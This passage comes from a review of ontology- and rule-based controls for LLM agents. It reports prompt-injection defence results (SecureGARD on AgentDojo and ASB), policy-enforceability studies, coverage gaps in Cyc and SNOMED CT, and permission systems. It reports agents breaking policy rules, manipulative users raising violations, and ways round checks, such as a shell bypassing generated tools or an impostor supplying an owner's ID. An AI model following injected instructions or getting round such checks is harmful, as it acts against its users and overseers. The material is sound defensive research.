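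Xiong and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with four random seeds and saw no successes in 1,908 attacked runs, but each seed used the same 477 attacks. If those 477 were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of up to about 0.6% would still be consistent with seeing none. Real attackers do not choose attacks at random, however, and nobody wrote the benchmarks' attacks to exploit mistakes in SecureGARD's grounding.

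### How much of the protection comes from the ontology

Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and reran GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. Without any defence, about 130 of the 477 attacks would succeed. When they removed the ontology's check of requirements against current facts, the attack success rate rose from zero to 0.21%, or one run in 477. Removing the rule that ties actions to the user's goal raised it to 1.7%, or about eight runs. That rule is an axiom in the schema, but ordinary code enforces an equivalent, so it is unclear whether the ontology is responsible for the rule's effect.

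The ontology made a much larger difference to task completion. Without the shared classes of action, completion fell by 34.1 percentage points in harmless runs and 29.3 points under attack. Turning off the recovery step, which lets a waiting action obtain what it lacks, lowered completion by 8.3 and 9.8 points, respectively, and let no attacks through.

A trace of the 477 attacked runs points the same way:

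| Event | Runs |
|---|---|
| SecureGARD altered at least one tool output before the model read it | 421 |
| The model proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal | 38 |
| The engine rejected or deferred such an action | 13 |
| Such an action ran | 26 |
| The attack succeeded | 0 |

The engine let an action of this kind through in 26 of the 38 runs where the model proposed one, and blocked one in 13, so at least one run had both. None of the 26 completed the attacker's goal, and the paper does not explain why. Perhaps the altered outputs had already lost some detail the attack needed.

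Altering the outputs probably provided most of the protection, because the model proposed a matching action in only 8% of runs. None of the reported variants omits this step, so its share is unknown.

The best evidence for the ontology comes from the ASB benchmark. Without protection, 49.1% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded. SecureGARD reduced this to 4.3% with its initial ontology, and to zero with 24 more axioms learned from AgentDojo training runs. The added axioms therefore stopped attacks on a benchmark that wasn't used to produce them, but the system had already achieved most of the reduction without them.

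### Tools built from the ontology

Designers can give the agent only tools whose class is fixed in advance, instead of classifying calls after the model has made them. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* takes this approach with an agent that reads chemistry papers and enters their contents in a database. A language model first writes a set of Python functions from the schema. Each function becomes a tool, such as create_temperature, and the agent can change the database only through these tools.

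It is then clear which class a create_temperature call belongs to. The function also checks its arguments. In one example, a paper gives a temperature as "120 C", and the agent passes "C" as the unit. The function rejects it and lists the permitted units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent tries again with "degree Celsius", and the function creates the entry.

The researchers tested the system on 30 papers about metal-organic polyhedra, a family of cage-shaped molecules, and compared its entries with 6,705 hand-annotated items. The system produced 6,414 items, of which 5,415 matched the annotations, a precision of 0.844. The other 999 were complete enough for a database query to retrieve but did not match the annotations. A payment tool of this kind could guarantee that every recipient is a registered supplier, but not that the recipient is the supplier named on the invoice.

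The error messages mainly helped the agent produce complete records. When the researchers turned them off, the score for synthesis steps, which combines precision with the share of items found, fell from 0.843 to 0.572, mostly because the agent left things out. Scores for the other three kinds of information changed by 0.012 or less.

If someone used this design to govern an agent, the language model that writes the tools would have to translate the schema correctly, since an error in a tool affects every call to it. The agent would also have to have no other way to act. An agent that can open a command line, for example, can bypass the generated tools.

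### Known identifiers only

A factory experiment at Siemens addresses a smaller problem: models sometimes invent the names of things. Chethan describes an agent that had to report quality problems at an aerospace plant's bonding station. The station's identifier was S4, but the model queried the database for "BOND-1", which did not exist. The query returned nothing, so the agent concluded that the station had no problems, although S4 had the most defect reports on the line that week.

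Chethan tested how often the model Qwen3-32B invents identifiers, using 72 questions, one for each of 12 tools in each of six simulated industries. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented an identifier in 31 cases (43%). When they accepted only identifiers from the ontology, it invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

The zero is guaranteed, because a gate in front of the database rejects any identifier missing from the ontology. The 72 correct results are more informative, because the model could have picked a real but wrong station. However, these small sites had few stations to choose from, and the questions were routine, with no deliberate ambiguity. A plant with hundreds of similar machines would be a harder test.

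The experiment is also weak evidence for ontologies as such. Chethan concedes that an ordinary list of allowed values would probably have removed most of the errors, and the study did not test such a list on its own. Checking an identifier only requires looking it up in a plain data file, so a company could adopt this safeguard without a reasoner.

### Rules extracted from demonstrations

Writing requirements by hand takes time, so *OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extracts them from recordings of successful runs. Its main test is ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science with 30 types of task.

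A language model converts each recorded step into a standard form. A program then infers rules for how actions affect the world by comparing the facts before and after each action. It infers which actions must come first by looking at the five actions before each occurrence of a target action and calculating what share of them were a particular action. If the share exceeds a threshold, that action becomes a prerequisite. When the agent later proposes an action, OntoGuard blocks it if a prerequisite is missing or the action isn't possible with the objects involved, and returns the reason to the model. In a plant-breeding task, for example, it stops the agent from opening a beehive before the plants have flowered.

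The calculation cannot distinguish required actions from habitual ones. If experts perform the target action ten times, the program examines 50 earlier actions, and an action that appears once before each target scores 10/50, or 0.2. It gets that score whether the target is impossible without it or the experts always did it first out of habit.

With GPT-4, OntoGuard scored 89.56 out of 100 on average. The best earlier method, DGAP, scored 85.91, and ReAct, a basic agent loop with no such rules, scored 36.43. OntoGuard was weaker on tasks with several good solutions. On a task about electrical conductivity, it succeeded in 78% of runs, compared with 88% for ReAct. Liu and colleagues suggest that OntoGuard blocked valid ways to wire the circuit because the recordings contained one standard way. On one short biology task, removing the rules about order raised the score from 91.6 to 98.5.

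A program can learn what actions do from demonstrations more reliably than it can learn which actions are permitted. If clinic staff always open the appointment calendar before a patient's record, the program may conclude that they must. It also cannot learn a prohibition that everyone obeys, because recordings of careful staff lack both the forbidden actions and many harmless ones that nobody needed. Somebody who knows the clinic's rules would still have to tell these apart.

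### An ontology in the prompt

Some systems use an ontology only to inform the model. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, tested this use on FAOS, a platform Tuan developed for business agents. FAOS also uses its ontology to filter which tools an agent can see, but the experiment graded written answers to questions.

The researchers set 50 tasks, ten from each of five industries: financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. Each model answered every task under four conditions:

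1. It received no information about the industry.
2. It received ordinary paragraphs taken from the ontology's source documents.
3. It received the ontology itself, in a structured format.
4. It received the ontology, and a second program flagged poor answers without changing them.

Three models and three repetitions brought the total to 50 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,800 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models tested, graded all the answers.

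With Claude Sonnet 4 as the answering model, the average scores under the four conditions were 0.58, 0.83, 0.77 and 0.80. Giving the model information about the industry clearly helped, but presenting it as an ontology rather than ordinary paragraphs made no significant difference on any of the four measures. With Gemma 4, one of the other models, the ontology did better on one measure, how well answers fitted the agent's assigned role. For the familiar insurance term "combined ratio", the ontology lowered Claude's score from 0.81 to 0.50.

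Even the gain over giving the model no information is hard to interpret. The researchers drew the answer key from the same documents as the paragraphs and the ontology, so in three of the four conditions the model had seen source material for the correct answers. The gain was largest for the Vietnamese industries, which fits the researchers' explanation that such text helps most on subjects a model's training covered least.

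The experiment offers little support for using an ontology to control actions. A model can ignore anything in its prompt, and nothing in this set-up would have stopped it. Tuan and Sanyal propose a program that would check answers against the ontology, but they have not built it.

### Shell commands, web pages and camera images

Business tools are easy to match to the ontology's classes. A tool such as send_payment does one thing and has named arguments, so an engineer can classify it before deployment and then concentrate on checking the recipient and the amount.

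A general-purpose tool such as run_command can't be matched to a single class in advance because it accepts any shell command, so each call has to be classified separately. Copying a confidential file to another folder is harmless if the folder is private, but it is a data breach if a web server publishes the folder. If the command starts a script, its effects depend on what the script does, and the mathematician Henry Rice showed in 1953 that no program can determine this correctly for every possible script.

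An engine can still recognize a short list of simple commands and block the rest, though this gives up much of what makes a shell useful. Running the agent in an isolated environment limits the damage its commands can do, and requires no ontology to classify them.

Clicks on web pages are harder to classify. Clicking a button marked "Continue" might open the next screen or place an order, and whoever controls the page writes the label. A program that classifies clicks by reading the page therefore relies on text that an attacker may have written. SecureGARD's rule against turning free text into facts is meant to avoid this. If the website offers a programming interface with typed calls, the agent can use that instead, and the problem becomes much closer to the business case.

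A robot's cameras do not produce class labels, so a learned model has to supply them. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for simulated household robots that checks plans against an OWL ontology of hazards. The system can infer, for example, that a metal pot in a running microwave may cause sparks, and it sends this explanation to the language model that made the plan.

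Vision-language models obtain the facts about a scene in three stages. They list the objects, examine a cropped image of each to determine its material and condition, and work out how the objects are arranged. In 30 test scenes, the descriptions were 76.3% accurate on average and took almost three minutes each to produce. A pipeline built around a conventional object detector was twice as fast but only 35.8% accurate.

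An accuracy of 76.3% is low for a safety check that needs several facts at once. If it applied to each label separately and the errors were independent, three labels would all be right only 44% of the time (0.763³).

Wu and colleagues report that their system executed no hazardous plans, compared with 11.9% for the same kind of planner working alone. For this test, they replaced the vision models' output with facts that people had checked by hand. This is a fair way to test the reasoning separately, but it does not show that a robot relying on its camera would be as safe. Adding the safety rules to the planner's prompt, without a reasoner, achieved most of the improvement, reducing hazardous plans to 0.9%.

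The researchers also deliberately put errors into the facts, and the system stopped to ask a question every time. Their examples are an object labelled as both plastic and metal, and a liquid of unknown type. A reasoner can detect the contradiction in the first and the gap in the second. But if the vision model labels a metal pot only as plastic, there is no contradiction or gap to detect. The hazard rule would not apply, and the check could approve putting the pot in the microwave.

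## Coverage gaps in Cyc and SNOMED CT

Nobody can match a tool call to the right class if the ontology lacks that class. Coverage is the share of cases in practice that an ontology or rule set can represent correctly. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a week, and the ontology has suitable classes for every relevant feature of 900 of them, the ontology's coverage that week is 90%.

The coverage percentage depends on choices about which cases to count, whether to weigh a rare case as heavily as a daily one, and whether to accept a class that only roughly fits. Cyc, the most ambitious attempt at broad coverage, never had an agreed list of cases to count.

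### Writing down common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. Expert systems, the programs of the time that imitated specialists, broke down outside their specialty. One might diagnose measles in a rusty car because the user had reported reddish spots. Lenat wanted to give such programs the knowledge that people never bother to state. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, lists several of the axioms, including these three:

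- A person must be awake to eat.
- People's noses are usually visible, but their hearts are not.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a critical history of the project, the staff began by encoding encyclopedia articles, then decided to encode what the articles leave out. In one early exercise, they took the sentences "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened" and listed what a reader must already know to follow them, such as what death and war are and why a general might mourn an enemy. They then wrote each piece of knowledge in a logical language and tested it. They estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes, including debugging.

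Gaps led to strange conclusions. Cyc once derived that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. Its axioms included the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

Lenat did not plan to write everything by hand. Once the ontology was large enough, Cyc was supposed to read ordinary text and add the rest itself. The predictions of when this would happen, most of them collected by Liu, kept moving:

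| Year | Size | What Lenat and his colleagues reported or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1 million assertions | They had encoded 0.1% of common sense, and Cyc needed 10–50% before it could learn by itself |
| 1990 | Not stated | The midterm report said that Cyc was on schedule to reach that point by 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million axioms | Cyc was approaching that point, and hopes for machine reading and learning within ten years were "very high" |
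| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | Cyc would have 100 million by 2007, about as many as a typical person knows |
| 2015 | 15 million assertions | Cyc was 95% of the way to learning by itself |

The size barely changed between 1989 and 1995, at least partly because the staff re-entered the axioms in a new language.

These estimates are inconsistent. If 1 million assertions were 0.1% of common sense, then 10% would be 100 million, and 15 million would be at most 15% of that. Perhaps the team had revised its estimate of the total, or the later assertions were more useful. Nobody outside the project could tell, because it published no measurement of coverage.

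Liu estimates that Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years of labor. At the early rate of 80 minutes per rule, 30 million rules would have taken 40 million hours, or 20,000 person-years. Most of the assertions must therefore have been much easier to produce than the early rules, so the total is a poor measure of how much common sense Cyc contains. Lenat also considered the number of axioms misleading. For example, a single axiom that occupations rarely overlap replaces a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

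Liu concludes that Cyc failed because it never learned by itself or showed general intelligence. That is fair judged by Lenat's goal, but a rule book for agents doesn't need to do either. A better test for this purpose is how well hand-written knowledge covers a subject defined in advance.

### Seventy pages of chemistry

Project Halo tested whether systems could use encoded textbook knowledge to answer new exam questions. In 2002, Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, hired three teams to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The teams came from Cycorp (the company that develops Cyc), the research institute SRI International and the German firm Ontoprise. They had four months and 50 sample questions. Their systems then had to answer 100 new questions in the style of the exam for Advanced Placement chemistry, a college-level course for American high-school students.

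The teams translated the exam questions into their own formal languages over two weeks, and a committee checked the translations. The test therefore left out the work of interpreting English. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations separately.

The systems scored between about 30% and 50% for correct answers overall, mostly above 40%, which was better than Vulcan had expected. That was roughly equivalent to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, slightly better than the average student's 2.82. On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise got about 70% and Cycorp slightly over 50%.

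Cycorp's system came last overall, although its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others. This was partly because of how it handled multiple-choice questions. When it could not prove one answer right, it tried to prove the others wrong, and it sometimes returned several answers, which earned no credit. It did slightly better than the other two systems on questions that needed a worked answer, but the evaluators found no measurable benefit from the additional knowledge.

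An analysis of the lost points found several causes:

- **Errors in the knowledge.** Some axioms were wrong, left out an assumption or were at the wrong level of generality. SRI, which came first, had four chemists on its team, while the other two relied on knowledge engineers who were not chemists.
- **Missing topics.** Several teams had large gaps on net ionic equations, for example.
- **Missing ways to use the knowledge.** One question asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. All three systems contained the relevant facts, but none had a method for comparing them.
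- **Poor explanations.** Some of Cycorp's ran to more than 16 pages.

All three systems also failed a question about phenol, a weak acid, in a very dilute solution. The usual shortcut estimates the concentration of hydrogen ions by multiplying the acid's concentration by its acid constant and taking the square root. This gives √(10⁻⁵ × 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, or a pH of about 7.4, which can't be right because an acid solution should have a pH below 7. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions from the water itself, which matter only when the solution is extremely dilute. The exam asked for an explanation of the absurd result, which requires knowing both the rule and when it stops working.

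Encoding cost each team about $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. Language models can now draft axioms, so the same work would presumably cost much less today, though someone who knows the subject would still have to check the drafts.

Ontoprise first encoded the textbook without looking at Vulcan's sample questions, and its system could then handle only about 30% of them. Revising the knowledge base against those questions raised the figure to about 70%. SRI started with the sample questions and worked backwards. Its first place doesn't prove that this method was better, since SRI also had the chemists, but Ontoprise's improvement shows how much encoders can miss when they work only from a text. A company that writes an agent's rule book from its policy manual, without looking at what the agent does, is likely to leave similar gaps.

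### The case for Cyc

Cycorp has sold its system to customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project at the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors typed requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". The software was meant to return the right patients and the reasoning behind each choice. A system for banks flagged a possible case of insider trading after it found from an organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other and inferred that they knew each other. This example shows what general knowledge can add to a specialized system, since a banker might never think to write that rule.

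The Cleveland project also provides the best argument for a broad ontology. According to figures Lenat presented in 2019, as reported by Liu, the project required 120,000 new assertions, but Cyc already contained 95% of the assertions it used to answer the clinic's queries. If so, most of the knowledge a medical application needs is not specifically medical. The Halo result suggests the opposite, and it came from independent graders, whereas the 95% figure came from the company. Liu adds that the known commercial uses of Cyc rely on standard techniques that firms such as Oracle and IBM also sell.

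*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argues that language models produce plausible answers without reliable reasoning, and should be combined with a system like Cyc, which can show every step of an argument and where each premise came from. Language models have become much better at reasoning since then, which weakens the first claim. The case for adding a system like Cyc does not depend on it covering all of common sense, because an ontology with many gaps can still show the steps and premises behind the conclusions it does reach.

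*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) builds on that proposal, but describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that this may be partly because Cyc is closed and proprietary. Cycorp did release some of Cyc, and *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (2006), by Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues at Cycorp, describes an open-source portion called OpenCyc and a larger version for researchers. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017 and closed the research version around 2019.

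Cyc's secrecy makes it impossible to determine how good its coverage is. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who both favor symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its contents. Several organizations had evaluated it but kept the results private. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 30 million assertions are common sense and how many cover specialized subjects such as terrorism or heart surgery. They also can't test the full system on a sample of everyday questions. Cyc may therefore be better than its reputation. In the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus argues that somebody still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense, whatever became of Cyc.

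### SNOMED CT and the words doctors use

SNOMED CT, the clinical terminology, has a narrower purpose than Cyc, and outsiders can test it. According to *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, it goes back to a 1965 list of pathology terms, and health care providers in over fifty countries use it. Its concepts fall into 19 hierarchies, such as procedures and body structures. Users can combine concepts, for instance by adding a side of the body to an injury, so the terminology doesn't need a ready-made concept for every phrase.

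*Evaluation of the content coverage of SNOMED CT* (2006) tested the terminology on 4,996 descriptions of patients' problems from the Mayo Clinic. Two physicians judged whether SNOMED CT could express each one, and a third settled disagreements. When concepts could be combined, it could express 92.3% exactly. Missing synonyms and modifiers accounted for some of the rest.

The researchers chose the most common descriptions at the clinic, so the 92.3% figure is weak evidence of how well SNOMED CT covers rare problems, where gaps are more likely. But they counted each description once, however many patients had it. If the gaps were mostly among the less frequent descriptions, SNOMED CT could express more than 92.3% of actual entries.

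*Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* (Schuler, Sedlmayr and Henke, 2026) tested whether single SNOMED CT concepts, without combinations, could represent 189 factors that affect doctors' decisions, including the patient's preferences, the physician's experience and conditions at the hospital. The study found some match for 154 factors (81.5%), but only 108 (57.1%) had a concept with the same meaning. For the other 46, the best concept was broader, narrower or only overlapped.

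SNOMED CT had a match for 70 of the 75 factors concerning the patient (93.3%), but only 7 of the 14 concerning the institution. The 50% is a rough figure because the sample is small, but weaker coverage of institutional factors makes sense, since the terminology's designers set out to describe patients. The rules for a hospital's agent would often depend on institutional facts, such as which department owns a record, who is on duty, or whether a committee has approved a study. A company that adopts an established ontology for its agent may therefore find most of the gaps in the part its rules need most.

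Coverage can fall much further when users can request any term. *From Admission to Discharge* cites a team that built an extension of SNOMED CT and accepted any term users requested, however specific. Only 33% of the resulting concepts mapped directly to SNOMED CT.

| Cases | Standard for a match | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Common patient problems at the Mayo Clinic | Exact, combinations allowed | 92.3% |
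| Factors in doctors' decisions | Any related single concept | 81.5% |
| Factors in doctors' decisions | A single concept with the same meaning | 57.1% |
| Any term that users requested | Direct mapping | 33% |

These figures show that a claim such as "our ontology covers 90% of cases" means little without the list of cases and the standard for a match. They come from different versions of SNOMED CT, but they are not evidence that it got worse.

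### Naming a case and reasoning about it

The Halo systems did worse than SNOMED CT largely because their test required more. The Mayo reviewers checked only whether the terminology had the words for a problem, while the Halo graders checked whether a system could work out the answer to a new question and explain it, which takes correct rules as well as the right vocabulary. Cyc's broader subject is not enough to explain the difference, because Halo covered only seventy pages of chemistry, a far narrower subject than medicine, and the systems still lost half or more of the marks.

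An agent's rule book is closer to SNOMED CT than to Cyc because most of the work is naming the action and its object, after which the reasoning may take only a step or two. An agent with a fixed set of business tools also has a log of actual cases, which Cyc lacked. An engineer can draw a few hundred past tool calls at random, count how many have a correct class, and add classes for the ones that don't. The count measures how well the ontology's classes cover the tool calls, not how much of the written policy a program can check.

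Even with 92.3% coverage, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would make 77 for which the ontology has no correct class. Under default-deny with narrowly worded permissions, the engine would refuse most of these, and a team that faces these refusals every day will be tempted to create a class called "other" and permit it. A company should therefore check what share of calls its engine refuses before it relies on default-deny to make gaps harmless.

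### Exceptions that nobody listed

An ontology can have a class for every object in its domain and still contain rules that fail in unusual circumstances. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem: nobody can list all the conditions under which an ordinary rule fails. In his example, a person with a rowing boat can cross a river unless the oars are missing, the oars are broken, the oars don't fit the rowlocks, the boat leaks, or some other obstacle arises that the list left out.

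McCarthy's remedy was to gather the exceptions under one heading:

HasBoat(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → CanCross(x)

Under the rule, anyone with a boat can cross if nothing about the situation is abnormal. As in Datalog, the program treats the situation as normal unless its facts imply otherwise, so it doesn't need a complete list of obstacles. Its conclusion will be wrong whenever an obstacle has not been recorded.

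Lenat explains that Cyc's axioms are similarly true only by default. For example, people normally can't see another person's heart, but a surgeon can during an operation. Cyc therefore stores axioms in separate contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that everyone involved is healthy and sighted and that there is enough light. This makes many exceptions manageable, but the list of assumptions can be incomplete, just as the list of obstacles to crossing the river can.

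Permissions for agents have this problem too. Suppose an agent may pay any invoice from an approved supplier. The company would not want it to pay if the invoice is a duplicate, the goods never arrived, or the supplier's bank details changed the day before. Default-deny doesn't block these payments, because they match the permission. The company can add requirements, such as a delivery record and a month without changes to the bank details. The engine will then refuse to authorize a payment whenever one of them is not established, but it can only check the requirements that somebody thought to add.

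A rule book has one advantage over a description of the world, because an organization can decide what it permits but not what is physically true. If a company decides that a treasury officer's signature is sufficient for a payment, that permission has no hidden exceptions under company policy, even if the company later regrets a particular payment.

Limiting what an agent can do is often more useful against unforeseen exceptions than extending its ontology. If the agent can spend at most $500 a day, any forgotten exception can cost at most $500 a day in payments. Enforcing this limit requires a reliable running total but very few ontology classes.

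## How much of an agent's rule book a program can check

For rules about action, the useful measure of an ontology's coverage is the share of a company's policy requirements that a program can check. An ontology could have a class for every tool call an agent makes and still leave much of the policy unenforced. A requirement may go unchecked because nobody wrote it down precisely, because it depends on something a program cannot determine, or because nobody built the check.

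*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. Its three studies at Carnegie Mellon University look at these problems in turn.

### How often designers state checkable rules

The researchers began with existing benchmarks. A search of papers from January 2022 to March 2026 returned 553 candidates, of which 80 turned out to be benchmarks for the safety or security of tool-using agents. The team then sorted these by how precisely their designers state what the agent must and must not do:

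| What the designers state | General-purpose agents | Agents with a narrow job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirements | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Goals whose key terms they leave undefined | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| General rules that a program or person could verify | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |

So 68 of the 80 (85%) contain no verifiable requirement. AgentHarm, for example, expects an agent to refuse to forge a passport but never tells it that safety comes before obedience. Others tell the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. An example of a verifiable rule, from an airline benchmark, is that the agent cannot help with a cancellation if the customer has already flown any part of the trip.

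All five benchmarks with general verifiable rules concern agents with a narrow job, but 20 of the 25 narrow benchmarks have no such rules. A narrow job therefore makes it possible to list the rules but doesn't ensure that anyone does. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to business practice, because a bank's compliance department has probably written more precise rules than most researchers needed.

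### Three rule books, one requirement at a time

In the second study, Hong and colleagues asked which requirements ordinary program code could enforce. They used two human-written rule books: the airline policy of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and the policy of CAR-bench, which tests in-car voice assistants.

They wanted a third policy from another field but could not recover consistent rules from existing test data, partly because the labels conflicted. Instead, they had language models write a policy for MedAgentBench, whose agent works with electronic medical records. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements, and an automated hazard analysis added another 38. This analysis looks for ways a system could cause harm and derives requirements to prevent them.

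The researchers set aside sentences that merely give information or that no agent could act on, and classified the rest by hand:

| Rule book | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Enforceable by validating the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (written by people) | 51 | 42 (82%) | 34 |
| Car assistant (written by people) | 18 | 17 (94%) | 11 |
| Medical records (written by models) | 57 | 34 (60%) | 16 |
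| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 |

Validating a tool call means testing a condition before the tool runs, such as whether the ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Three other simple methods bring the total to 88 of the 93, or 95%: restricting the format of the model's output, asking the user to confirm through a fixed dialogue, and sending prewritten replies. The other five, all in the medical policy, require a program to track the order of actions or the flow of data.

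Code could enforce 74% of the requirements on average, but the share was 86% (59 of 69) for those that people wrote and only 60% for those that models wrote. Medicine may be harder to regulate than air travel, or models may write vaguer rules, and the study can't separate the two explanations. It also gives every requirement equal weight, so a rule about tone counts as much as a rule against changing the wrong patient's record.

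### The requirements that resisted

The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups:

- Tone and persona: a medical assistant should remain neutral and avoid offering medical judgment.
- No invented information: the airline agent should say nothing that did not come from the user or the tools.
- Following a procedure: the airline agent should ask for the customer's details before asking about the trip.
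- Common sense: the airline agent should not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it".

Most of these requirements concern what the agent says, whereas a policy engine checks the agent's tool calls. An agent that processes invoices without talking to anyone might therefore have fewer of them. An ontology wouldn't help much with these requirements, because each message would still need grounding.

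Hong and colleagues suggest a stricter wording for the compensation rule: block the compensation tools until the customer's response exactly matches the word "compensation". A programmer could also loosen this and accept any message that contains the word. Four possible messages show how the versions differ:

| Customer's message | Explicit request? | Reply must be exactly "compensation" | Reply must contain "compensation" |
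|---|---|---|---|
| "Compensation" | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| "I want compensation for the delay" | Yes | Block | Allow |
| "You owe me something for this" | Arguably | Block | Block |
| "I don't want compensation, just a seat" | No | Block | Allow |

The exact match guarantees that no compensation tool runs unless the customer has typed the word, but it also blocks requests made in a normal sentence. The agent could tell customers what to type, but that comes close to offering compensation unprompted, which the original rule forbids. The looser version works for more customers but also lets the tool run for someone who has just declined compensation.

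Both versions also leave out part of the original rule, which forbids making an offer. They block a tool, but the agent can make an offer in plain text without calling any tool. Covering that would require checking the agent's messages as well.

A program can also interpret the conversation. The airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for FORGE, their Datalog system, blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer has asked for bags. The rule is exact, but its accuracy depends on the program that decides whether the customer asked. A button labelled "request compensation" would avoid this dependence, since a click needs no interpretation.

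### What happens when the checks run

In the third study, the researchers ran agents with and without the checks while a language model played the user. The agent's prompt contained the full policy in every run, so the runs without checks measure how well a model follows rules in its prompt.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke a rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
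|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, 50 tasks with a manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero in every test. This was inevitable because the researchers counted violations with the same checks they used to block them. The figures exclude violations of the requirements that code cannot enforce.

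The completion rates rose in every test, although the increases in the two airline tests could easily be chance. These rates are more informative because refusals might be expected to make an agent less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries something permitted, instead of finishing with a wrong result. Newer models would presumably break fewer rules unaided, leaving the checks less to correct.

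Programs enforced 24 of the 57 medical requirements (42%), although 34 were enforceable. The benchmark already enforced one, and the researchers built checks for 23. They left out the other ten because they lacked the necessary medical expertise, such as knowing which dosage units suit which drug.

Some checks also rely on the model for their inputs. To verify who owns a ticket, the researchers added a user ID argument to the cancellation tool, and the model fills it in. If an impostor gives the model the owner's ID, the check passes unless the system has authenticated the customer separately.

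The researchers wrote their checks as ordinary code, so the study provides little evidence about ontologies. If anything, it suggests that most rules for a narrow agent don't need one. The dosage rules may be an exception, because they require many facts about many drugs, which a medical ontology could supply to a simple check.

### Who bears the cost of a gap

When no rule applies to a call, the default setting determines whether the call is allowed. Suppose an agent makes 100 such calls a week, two of which would do harm, and each refusal takes $5 of someone's time to sort out.

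- Under default-deny, the company spends 100 × $5 = $500 a week and prevents both harmful calls.
- Under default-permit, it spends nothing on refusals and suffers both.

Default-deny is cheaper if a harmful call costs more than $250 on average. If the two harmful calls are mistaken payments of $10,000 each, default-permit costs the company $20,000 a week. If they are wasted searches, default-permit is the better choice.

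*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows how badly default-permit can fail when the tools change. Zhang and Jiang tested a safety system whose first layer is 46 Datalog rules. The full system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, the benchmark with the forged passport. On AgentDojo, the rules alone caught one attack goal in 27. They had been derived from AgentHarm's tools, such as shell commands, so they did not mention AgentDojo's send_money or send_email, and the system allowed any tool that no rule named.

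A language model without special training flagged 16 of the same 27. Zhang and Jiang conclude that understanding an action's meaning transfers to new tools better than rules do. But the comparison favors the model, because it read a description of the attacker's goal instead of the tool call. A rule about payments in general might also have transferred if someone had classified send_money as a payment. Default-deny would have stopped all the unlisted tools, but it would also have stopped the agent's legitimate work.

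Real systems fall somewhere between the two defaults. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured where by testing whether systems would allow calls that an agent could have made but didn't. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Changing some other standing order would use the same tool but isn't needed for the task, so a system that allows it leaves the agent with an unnecessary privilege.

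The researchers generated 10,471 such tests from 97 tasks. They weighted each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment. AgentDojo's own scoring confirms only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules for generating calls. The results below use Claude Sonnet 5 wherever a system needs a model:

| System | Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm | Necessary calls allowed |
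|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100% | 100% |
| List of the tools each task needs | 35.5% | 100% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% |

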